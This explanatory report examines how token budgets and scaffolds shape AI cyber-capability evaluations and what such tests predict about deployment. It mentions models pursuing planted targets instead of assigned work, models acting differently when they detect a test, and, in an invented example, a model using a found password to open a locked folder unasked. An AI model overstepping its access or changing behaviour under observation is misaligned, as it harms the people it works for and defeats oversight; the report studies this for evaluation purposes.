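# Can AI cyber evaluations with long inference budgets predict what a model does in real deployment?

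## What cyber evaluations measure and what a prediction would be

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can carry out hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking control of a computer network. Governments, AI developers and specialist companies run these tests on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI started with questions in a chat window, then moved to self-contained puzzles and later to simulated attacks with many steps.

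Developers use cyber evaluation results to decide what protections a model needs, and governments use them to judge how fast the risk is growing. Both uses depend on external validity, the extent to which results from test conditions carry over to real ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to demonstrate external validity, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a group of government bodies that includes AISI. External validity is hard to define for hacking tests because "real conditions" can mean a customer's chat window, a criminal's server or the developer's own offices.

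### Agents, tokens and memory

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare one may be several. The model only produces text on its own, but it becomes an agent when software turns some of that text into actions. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, also supplies the instructions, the tools and any memory, so a test of an agent always measures the model and scaffold together.

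A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its recall gets worse as the window fills. Hacking tasks produce a lot of text, much of it program output and error messages, so a long run soon exceeds the window. The usual remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model summarizes the work so far, and the scaffold opens a fresh window with the summary in place of the history. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a scaffold that did this whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window of any model tested.

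Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later. In a simulated attack, the summary might leave out an odd setting on the second machine that matters when the agent reaches the twentieth. Some scaffolds therefore let the agent keep notes in a file, or give parts of the work to other agents that report back briefly. METR (2024), a research group that tests AI agents, said a scaffold should at minimum include a way to manage long tasks within context limits, though it described its guidelines as reasoned guesses.

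A token budget is the most text that a model may read and write during one attempt at a task. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and the model's reasoning towards it. Scaffolds usually resend the running history to the model at every step, so the same text can count many times. Much of a budget of tens of millions of tokens therefore goes to the agent rereading its own recent work. An agent that carries 100,000 tokens of history would use up a 50-million-token budget in roughly 500 steps.

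### Puzzles, simulated networks and spending limits

Most cyber evaluations use one of two kinds of task. In the first, called capture-the-flag (CTF), the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". Scoring is simple because the agent either retrieves the flag or does not. AISI sorts its CTFs into levels from technical non-expert to expert, and gives a model about five attempts at each task in the two hardest levels. AISI acknowledges that even the expert tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines.

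A cyber range comes closer to the length of a real attack than a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge does. It is a simulated network in which the agent starts from a foothold and works towards a goal, and evaluators can give partial credit for the milestones it passes. AISI's ranges have still been easier than many real networks. The ones it used for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools. The agent also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

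The evaluator must decide when to stop the agent. The limit may be a number of tokens, a number of turns, a length of time or a sum of money. AISI says in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that limits keep tests affordable and results comparable. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Costs add up because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. At that average price, five attempts at all 71 CTFs in the suite that McFadyen and colleagues describe would cost about $3,500 per model. Evaluators can also have reason to keep a limit low for comparability when they could afford a higher one. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its comparisons of models over time.

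A token limit has little effect on the score if the agent stops making progress before reaching it. Older models mostly did stop, but recent ones keep solving more tasks as the budget grows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore recommends replacing the single score with a capability curve, which plots the success rate against the token budget. If the curve is still rising where the evaluator stopped, the score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues connect the high end of the curve with what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the low end with what people with little money could.

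The score depends on what feedback the agent gets and how many answers it can submit, as well as on the budget. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues drew on, the agent learned whether it had completed the task, but not whether it had made partial progress. Allowing only one answer would make this a different test, even if the name stayed the same.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is an evaluator's work to get the best performance from a model. AISI described its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in July 2025. The techniques include improving prompts, providing tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several candidate answers, using a scaffold to guide the work, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training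 compute would have. A model tested with a careless setup can therefore perform like one from an earlier generation.

Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis in advance, run a pilot, keep test material from leaking into the tuning process, and report techniques that failed so that colleagues do not repeat them. The protocol also covers craft, such as how to design a scaffold and how to spot egregious setup failures before attributing poor results to the model. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and considers its more intuitive parts to be evolving norms. The wider field was no more settled half a year later, when *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

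Elicitation can also overfit. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompts and scaffold until a model passes a particular set of tasks may end up with a setup that works only on those tasks. To guard against this, the International Network recommends splitting the tasks three ways: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held out until the final measurement. Cyber suites are small, so this rule of thumb leaves few tasks for the final measurement. A suite of 71 CTFs would leave between 14 and 21. A single cyber range cannot be split this way, so a team that tunes its scaffold on one range needs another to test whether the improvement generalizes.

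How much elicitation is enough depends on which attackers the evaluator is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of developers' safety policies, quotes a policy under which elicitation resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The reviewers gave that policy 75% on this point and asked for more detail on what resources it assumed. That detail matters because a test at $10 a run may represent a lone criminal well but a state agency poorly.

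Safeguards complicate the measurement further. Released models come with trained refusals, request filters and monitors for misuse. If a model refuses a hacking task, it scores zero, which doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore often test a version with the safeguards switched off, sometimes a "helpful-only" model trained to follow instructions without refusing. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that the test team stands in for the people who might misuse the model, so the result indicates what those people could do only if the team is at least as capable as they are. The International Network asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice, since the same score means different things in the two cases.

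### Three meanings of deployment

Most users have access only to a *released product with safeguards*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for abuse and monitors that can halt an agent, and it limits who may use the most advanced cyber functions. It warns that these systems may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. A test that gives an agent 50 million uninterrupted tokens with safeguards off may therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do.

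*Misuse by an attacker who avoids the safeguards* is the case such a test fits best. The attacker may have found a jailbreak that works, or may run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can't monitor a downloaded model, and whoever downloads it can retrain it. Other people also keep improving what the model can do after the evaluation ends, by inventing better scaffolds and training methods. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* doubts that any test team could substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. It proposes repeating the test as methods improve, but the developer can respond to new results only while the model stays on the developer's own servers.

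*Internal use* means that a developer's own staff use the model, often before anyone outside the company has access. They mostly give it ordinary tasks such as programming and research. The risk is that, even when nobody intends an attack, the model takes an unauthorised step by itself inside the company that holds its parameters and training systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes safeguards for this setting, including a period of restricted access before wider internal use and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job. These precautions followed limited internal use of a long-running model, which exposed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, as the company disclosed in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

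### Four things a test might predict

The most modest prediction is a *lower bound on capability*, which means that the model can do at least what it did in the test. One success supports it, provided the success was genuine and the agent did not, for example, find a solution file left in the test environment. AISI made this kind of prediction about Claude Mythos Preview when it judged the model "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI still had to extrapolate somewhat, from a simulated weak network to real ones.

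Failure on an evaluation supports a much weaker conclusion than success does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* instead defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the harm a model could do in a given deployment. Both definitions are reasonable, but a developer who wants to call a model safe needs an upper bound, and a test that ran out of budget provides only a lower one.

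A test might instead predict which of two models will be more capable in deployment. That ranking can hold even if the scores themselves do not carry over. Both models should be tested with the same token budget, and preferably at several budgets, because two models that score alike after 2 million tokens may score very differently after 50 million. A model that ranks higher on average may also be worse at a particular task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

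Much of the policy interest is in whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity applies to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. No benchmark contains many real critical systems, so the developer has to infer from other evidence whether a model has reached this level. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it after combining benchmark scores with expert-led trials on a hardened browser and operating system.

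OpenAI holds that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but that a high score on them does not establish that it has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), however, states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Which view is right partly depends on the inference budget. If a model fails tasks well below the threshold, and its scores stopped improving as the budget grew, long before the limit, the case for ruling the threshold out is fairly good. If its scores are still rising at the limit, the case is weak. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not show otherwise.

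Predicting *unprompted behaviour* means predicting a propensity, which is what a system tends to do without being asked. The other three predictions concern capability, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), following earlier philosophical work, describes as what a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". An ordinary hacking test instructs the agent to attack, so it can't show whether the agent would attack without being told to.

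Measuring propensity requires a different test design. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would go after those instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI noted that the models ran without cyber safeguards and that the figures do not describe "normal production use". The International Network also points out that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, and that it may notice such a cue without mentioning it. Propensity matters more in long runs because an agent that keeps working has more chances to take an unwanted action.

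An invented example shows how these predictions differ. Suppose an institute tests two models, Alder and Birch, with safeguards off and 50 million tokens per attempt. On a simulated office network without defenders, Alder takes full control in 4 of 10 attempts and Birch in none. On a second network, with up-to-date software and active monitoring, both fail every time. The institute reports that Alder can take over at least some small, undefended networks and is stronger than Birch. It also reports that neither model reaches the developer's threshold, which requires success against hardened targets.

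A few months later, a security company tests both models, with the owner's permission, on the neglected network of a small retailer. Alder takes it over and Birch does not, so the lower bound and the ranking were right. Then a well-funded team gives Alder 500 million tokens and a better scaffold, and Alder breaks into a hardened network like the one it had failed to break into before. The threshold prediction was wrong, although every number in the institute's report was correct. Alder's developer also uses it to repair software overnight. During this work, Alder finds a locked folder, comes across an employee's password and uses it to get in, though nobody had asked it to get past the lock. The institute had not tested for this, because it had told the model to attack in every run. The released version of Alder refuses when customers ask for help with a break-in.

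## The AISI and Irregular experiment with larger token budgets

Until late 2025, few evaluators had a reason to give a model like the invented Alder 500 million tokens. They capped each attempt because they assumed a longer run would hardly change the score. In March 2026, after joint work with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. According to the study, the assumption had mostly been true, because many models plateaued quickly and extra budget added cost without adding successes. But AISI reported that the assumption appeared to have been failing for leading models since November 2025.

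### Why older models stopped making progress

AISI attributes the plateau to models keeping poor track of state, recovering badly from failures and planning badly over long stretches of work. State means what the agent has learned and changed so far, such as which machines are on the network and which passwords worked. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes how hard it is to retain such details as the context window fills up. An agent that loses track of a detail may rerun tests it has already done.

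Recovery from failure includes handling a command that returns an error, but the more serious failures are strategic, where the agent has to recognise that a whole approach will not work and switch to another. Planning means keeping thousands of separate actions directed toward the same goal. Irregular found that models were good at writing a correct command or reading a log, but much worse at deciding what to test next when they hit an obstacle.

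Extra tokens are little help to an agent with these weaknesses. If it commits to a dead end in its first million tokens and never notices, it uses the next nine million on the same dead end, so its success rate is the same at 10 million tokens as at 1 million.

On Irregular's hardest private tasks, leading models scored near zero until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributed the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Its graph could not separate these causes because it averaged the best models available at each date, and the scaffolds changed along with the models. To isolate the effect of token budget, evaluators had to run the same models on the same tasks and change only the limit.

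### The design

AISI and Irregular each tested models on a selection of their own private hacking tasks. Irregular keeps its tasks private because models may have seen public puzzles during training, which would inflate their scores. Both organisations tested models released before and during November 2025. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, 20 times the 2.5-million cap it used for comparing models over time. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is roughly one command and its result. AISI's scaffold used compaction, and Irregular took a similar approach.

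Turns can't be converted to tokens at a fixed rate, because the scaffold has a longer history to resend late in a run, so late turns use more tokens than early ones. The study is therefore closer to two similar experiments with consistent results than to one large experiment.

Evaluators can plot a whole capability curve from one set of attempts. They let each attempt run to the token limit and record how many tokens it had used when it succeeded. For any budget smaller than that number, they count the attempt as a failure. McFadyen and colleagues write this as a function *S*(*t*), which is 0 until the attempt succeeds and 1 from then on. The curve is the average of *S*(*t*) over all attempts, so it never falls as the budget grows.

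This method assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. That may not hold if the agent knows how many tokens it has left. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), an agent with too few tokens might "panic" and submit many of its solutions at the end.

### The results

With token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, recent models succeeded more often and solved tasks that no earlier attempt had solved. For about 8% of AISI's tasks (about six on a suite of 71), the first success came only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens, already four times AISI's usual cap, would have recorded a score of zero on all six.

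AISI describes the gains from the larger budget as substantial for both older and newer models, though newer models gained more. This suggests that older models had not simply stopped improving with more tokens. Compaction, which lets an agent continue its work beyond one context window, may be part of the explanation. Without it, an agent has little use for 50 million tokens, whichever model it uses, so the earlier scaffolds may have caused some of the old plateau.

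McFadyen and colleagues later drew on AISI's results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 71 tasks, with the same limit of 50 million tokens. All ten met the test for still improving at the limit, but the test was lenient. It required a model's success rate to be rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. With 355 attempts per model, two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would have been enough to pass.

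The comparison between models is more informative than the fact that all ten passed. McFadyen and colleagues ranked the models by how fast each improved once it had begun to solve tasks, then compared that ranking with the order of release. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean every later model improved faster than every earlier one. This supports the main claim of the March study on a wider set of models, although much of the evidence comes from the same institute and the same kind of task.

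### Success rises with the logarithm of the budget

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In other words, success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

*s*(*B*) = *s*(*B*₀) + *k* × log₂(*B* / *B*₀)

Here *s*(*B*) is the success rate at budget *B*, *B*₀ is a starting budget, and *k* is the gain per doubling.

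AISI illustrates why token budgets matter with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so the success rate rises by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, going from 2 million to 4 million tokens raises the success rate from 5% to about 10.4% and takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt. The last doubling, from 25 million to 50 million, adds the same 5.4 points but takes 25 million extra tokens.

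If the illustration continued on the same line, the model would need about 660 million tokens per attempt to succeed half the time and about 410 billion to succeed every time. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the line must bend somewhere, but the formula doesn't show where.

Later work by AISI suggests why the curve rises so smoothly. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take, so each larger budget lets the agent solve some harder tasks. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly across this scale, each doubling of the budget will add about as many solved tasks as the last. If the suite has no tasks in the middle of the scale, the curve will flatten there. The slope therefore depends on which tasks the evaluator chose as well as on the model. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*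 (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Irregular also found the logarithmic pattern on simulated networks.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether one long attempt is better than many short ones. In the same illustration, 50 million tokens would cover 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. If every attempt at every task had an independent 5% chance, at least one of the 25 would succeed about 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But a 5% average could equally mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case repeating short attempts would gain nothing. AISI's late solves look more like this second case because no shorter attempt had solved those tasks, so they probably needed a long run.

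### Cost per success

A bigger budget costs more, so an attacker has to decide whether the extra successes are worth the money. Irregular proposes to measure this as cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an example from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model solves a challenge in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, so someone who keeps trying can expect to spend $100 to succeed once. Many criminals can afford that, so a 1% success rate is not necessarily harmless.

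Irregular also published figures from two of its own challenges. In one, the model had to exploit the misuse of an encryption scheme. In the other, it had to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

| Irregular's challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
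| Movement through a network and a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeded more than twice as often on the network challenge as on the encryption challenge, but its cost per success, including the cost of failed runs, was over four times as high. Part of the reason is that Irregular stopped runs on the encryption challenge after 100 turns and let the others continue for up to 1,000. A successful run ends when the model reaches its goal, while a failed one may continue to the limit. Failed runs on the network challenge cost about $42 on average, six times as much as successful ones. If every successful run had cost less than $10, stopping each run at $10 would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $240.

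Setting the limit too low also raises the cost per success, because few attempts succeed before reaching it. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a hard challenge, and each attempt costs $1 for every 5 million tokens. With a limit of 5 million tokens, one attempt succeeds, at a total cost of $100. Continuing the other 99 to 20 million tokens costs up to $297 more and produces 24 more successes, so the cost per success falls to about $16. Continuing the remaining 75 to 50 million costs up to another $450 but produces only five more successes, at up to $90 each, and the overall cost per success rises to about $28.

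AISI and Irregular found that cost per success on their difficult challenges fell and then rose as the token budget grew. AISI attributes the rise to extra tokens eventually going mostly to runs that were already bound to fail, because the model had made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it could not solve at any budget. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid paying for unproductive tokens.

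That budget suits an evaluator who wants to know how cheaply an attack could succeed, but it is less suitable for finding out the most a model can do. In the example above, stopping at 20 million tokens would have missed five successes, and on another challenge the first success might come only after that point. A state agency with one important target may not care that the later successes cost $90 instead of $12.

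Individual runs in the study were fairly cheap. AISI's averaged around $10. Irregular's, at 1,000 turns, averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

Irregular considers cost a good guide to the risk from criminals who attack many targets, can try again after failing and need only an occasional success. For a spy who may lose access for good after one detected failure, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more. Because a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, Irregular suggests reporting token counts next to dollar amounts. Newer models aren't always cheaper to use. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved more of its multi-step scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success (*Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*), but that the later GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same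 per success as GPT-5.5 or slightly more (*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

If a model never succeeds, evaluators can't report a cost per success. Irregular treats such a result as a likely limit of the model's capability, but wants evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping. Failure after spending $10,000 on a task is much stronger evidence of such a limit than failure after spending $2.

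### Scaffolds, samples and other kinds of work

AISI acknowledges that it could not precisely separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'. Models with the same type of scaffold gained different amounts from longer runs, which is good evidence that the model affects the gain. It is weaker evidence of how large that effect is, because a scaffold may suit one model better than another. McFadyen and colleagues, who also used a single simple scaffold, expect that more elaborate scaffolds could change the scores.

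The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI warns that the curves and plateaus could shift with more data. Chance could especially affect the 8% figure. McFadyen and colleagues list the study as using ten attempts per task. A model that solves a task 10% of the time within 10 million tokens would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. If it then succeeded once at 30 million, the task would appear to need the larger budget. Some of the 8% may be tasks like this, but chance is unlikely to explain why the newer models' curves were steeper throughout.

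The study covered only hacking, and AISI cites METR's results as a sign that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per task and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. When METR raised the budget for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, its preliminary result barely changed. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so recent models do not always gain much from larger budgets.

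The pattern may not extend to all cybersecurity work. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) criticise the field for concentrating on attack skills under generous budgets. They tested defensive work, in which an agent investigates possible intrusions using a company's monitoring data. They found that success there depended more on disciplined tool use and finding the right records than on the reasoning budget. A government that measured only attack skills might therefore overestimate how much defenders would gain from spending more on the same models.

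### What a rising curve supports

If a developer tested the model in AISI's illustration at only 2 million tokens, they would report 5% and might conclude that the model was safely below a risk threshold. But the curve was still rising at that point, so 5% would be only a lower bound, and the model might be over the threshold at 50 million tokens. Readers often cannot tell whether a reported score is this kind of lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of benchmark results, in hacking and other fields, gave no token budget.

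This kind of lower bound assumes that the scaffold used in deployment is at least as good as the evaluator's. It is also more reliable for individual tasks than for success rates, since a measured rate of 30% might be a few points too high by chance.

A forecast requires more assumptions than a lower bound does. To predict the score at 500 million tokens from a line that ends at 50 million, an evaluator has to assume that the line stays straight for another 3.3 doublings. AISI reports that the latest models scored still higher with budgets above 100 million, which gives some support for extending the line a little. But AISI lists how to estimate long-run performance from cheaper runs as an open question, and it is still developing methods to do so. Predicting success against a real company would also require assuming that the company's network resembles the puzzles in difficulty and in how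 clearly the agent can tell whether an attempt has worked.

The tasks are becoming too easy for this kind of extrapolation. AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite, which would take a human expert up to 12 hours, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 solved all of its self-contained challenges. For such models, a flat curve near 100% means the suite has no harder tasks left, and a larger token budget cannot fix that.

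## How the budget changes estimates of task length and progress

AISI tracks AI progress in hacking by the length of task that a model can complete and the time it takes for that length to double. Its earlier estimates of both used a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In mid-2026 AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* that both estimates change a good deal when the cap rises. The study also covered software, mathematics, medicine and academic questions, so it gives some idea of which fields benefit from a larger budget.

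### Seven benchmarks

In the technical paper behind the study, McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. TerminalBench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many disciplines. In HealthBench, a grader marks medical answers against physicians' criteria. The other two benchmarks were AISI's 71 CTFs and The Last Ones, a simulated company network, for which the team reused earlier results.

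Each model made ten attempts at every public task. In five attempts, the system told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if the first kept submitting essentially the same answer.

According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, with budgets up to 5 million tokens, the gain was about 22%. At least the 22% appears to be a relative increase, because the paper reports an average rise of only 11.9 percentage points over the full range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens.

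The paper also measured how much models gained beyond the budgets that other evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (upper end) | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 7.3 million tokens | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
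| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software gains nearly vanish in this comparison because evaluators already use large budgets for software. On SWE-Bench Pro, going beyond 16 million tokens adds very little. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

On HealthBench, by contrast, a larger budget made almost no difference, even though the typical budget is tiny. Every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Consistent with this, models often replaced good answers with worse ones on HealthBench but kept correct answers on SWE-Bench Pro. A model can test a software repair by running the code, but it has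 no similar way to check a medical answer. McFadyen and colleagues allow for other causes, including gaps in medical knowledge, a grader that could not recognise further improvement and an unsuitable scaffold.

Feedback from the evaluator can partly make up for this. Letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.3 points without feedback on correctness and by 25.2 points with it. The hacking results all come from runs with such feedback, so they show how much a larger budget helps an agent that can tell when it has succeeded. The gain may be smaller where success is harder to recognise.

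### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them all in one attempt or split them across ten attempts of 1 million each. In one long attempt, the agent can build on what it has learned and fix its mistakes. Separate attempts start over, which helps when success depends on the approach the agent happens to try first.

On the public benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that split the same token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the short attempts succeeded. Splitting the budget raised average success from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but added only about 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 on TerminalBench. Tasks that require tools also needed a much larger total budget before splitting helped. Splitting began to help at about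 23,000 tokens on HealthBench but at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro, because an attempt at a software task achieves little until it has run for a while.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget into short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain why short attempts are a poor substitute for long ones. In the two agent evaluations they analysed, the number of tokens needed for a given task varied fairly little between successful runs, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose successful runs at some task nearly all take between 15 million and 30 million tokens. A run that ends at 5 million will almost certainly fail, and twenty more runs of that length will almost certainly fail too.

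Long attempts eventually lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, as in chess. Making more independent attempts gains 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in tokens. All four systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but their rate of gain peaked and then declined until extending a run was no better than making more independent attempts. An evaluator with a very large budget may therefore do best with several long attempts rather than one.

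### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's CTFs. In both sets the relationship followed a power law:

*T* = *c* × *h*^*α*

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *h* is the time the task takes a person, *c* is a constant and *α* is the exponent, which AISI estimates at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent is 1, a task that takes a person ten times longer needs ten times as many tokens. If it is 0.7, the task needs about five times as many (10^0.7).

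Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 2 million tokens to solve. A ten-hour task would then need at least 10 million to 20 million. With a cap of 2.5 million, an agent would have enough tokens for the first task but could not complete the second, however capable the model is. A fixed cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

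Token bills can rise without agents becoming less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes spending more because a task is larger from spending more relative to the cost of human labor. Under AISI's power law, tokens per hour of human work stay the same or fall as tasks get longer. With an exponent of 0.7, a ten-hour task uses about half as many tokens per human hour as a one-hour task.

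The law is only a rough guide for any one task. AISI reports significant variation around the trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved, so they leave out tasks that would have needed more tokens than the evaluators allowed. This may make long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, provides evidence on much longer tasks. The agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and its best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A single run on one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600. AISI cites a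 recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode and made progress that earlier models could not.

Models may have seen some of the original programs during training, but memorisation is probably not the main explanation for the result. Epoch AI screened for it and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. The amount of feedback the task provides is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to hacking. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program as often as it likes, compare outputs and score its own code against a set of visible tests. MirrorCode shows that agents can use a billion tokens productively under those conditions, but an agent attacking an unfamiliar network has no such running score.

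### How to estimate a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the model would succeed in 80% of attempts. AISI timed experts on over a third of the CTFs and used expert estimates of the human time for the rest. It then tested the model and worked out how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

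METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method, which is to fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line, to the results. With human time *h* on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* × log₂ *h*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *a* reflects the model's overall capability, and *b* reflects how much its success falls each time the task length doubles. The 80% horizon is the task length *h* at which *p* equals 0.8, which is 2^((*a* − 1.39)/*b*). A model with *b* = 0.7 that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

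A horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent may finish them in much less time than the horizon. Tasks of that length can also differ in how likely the agent is to succeed. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

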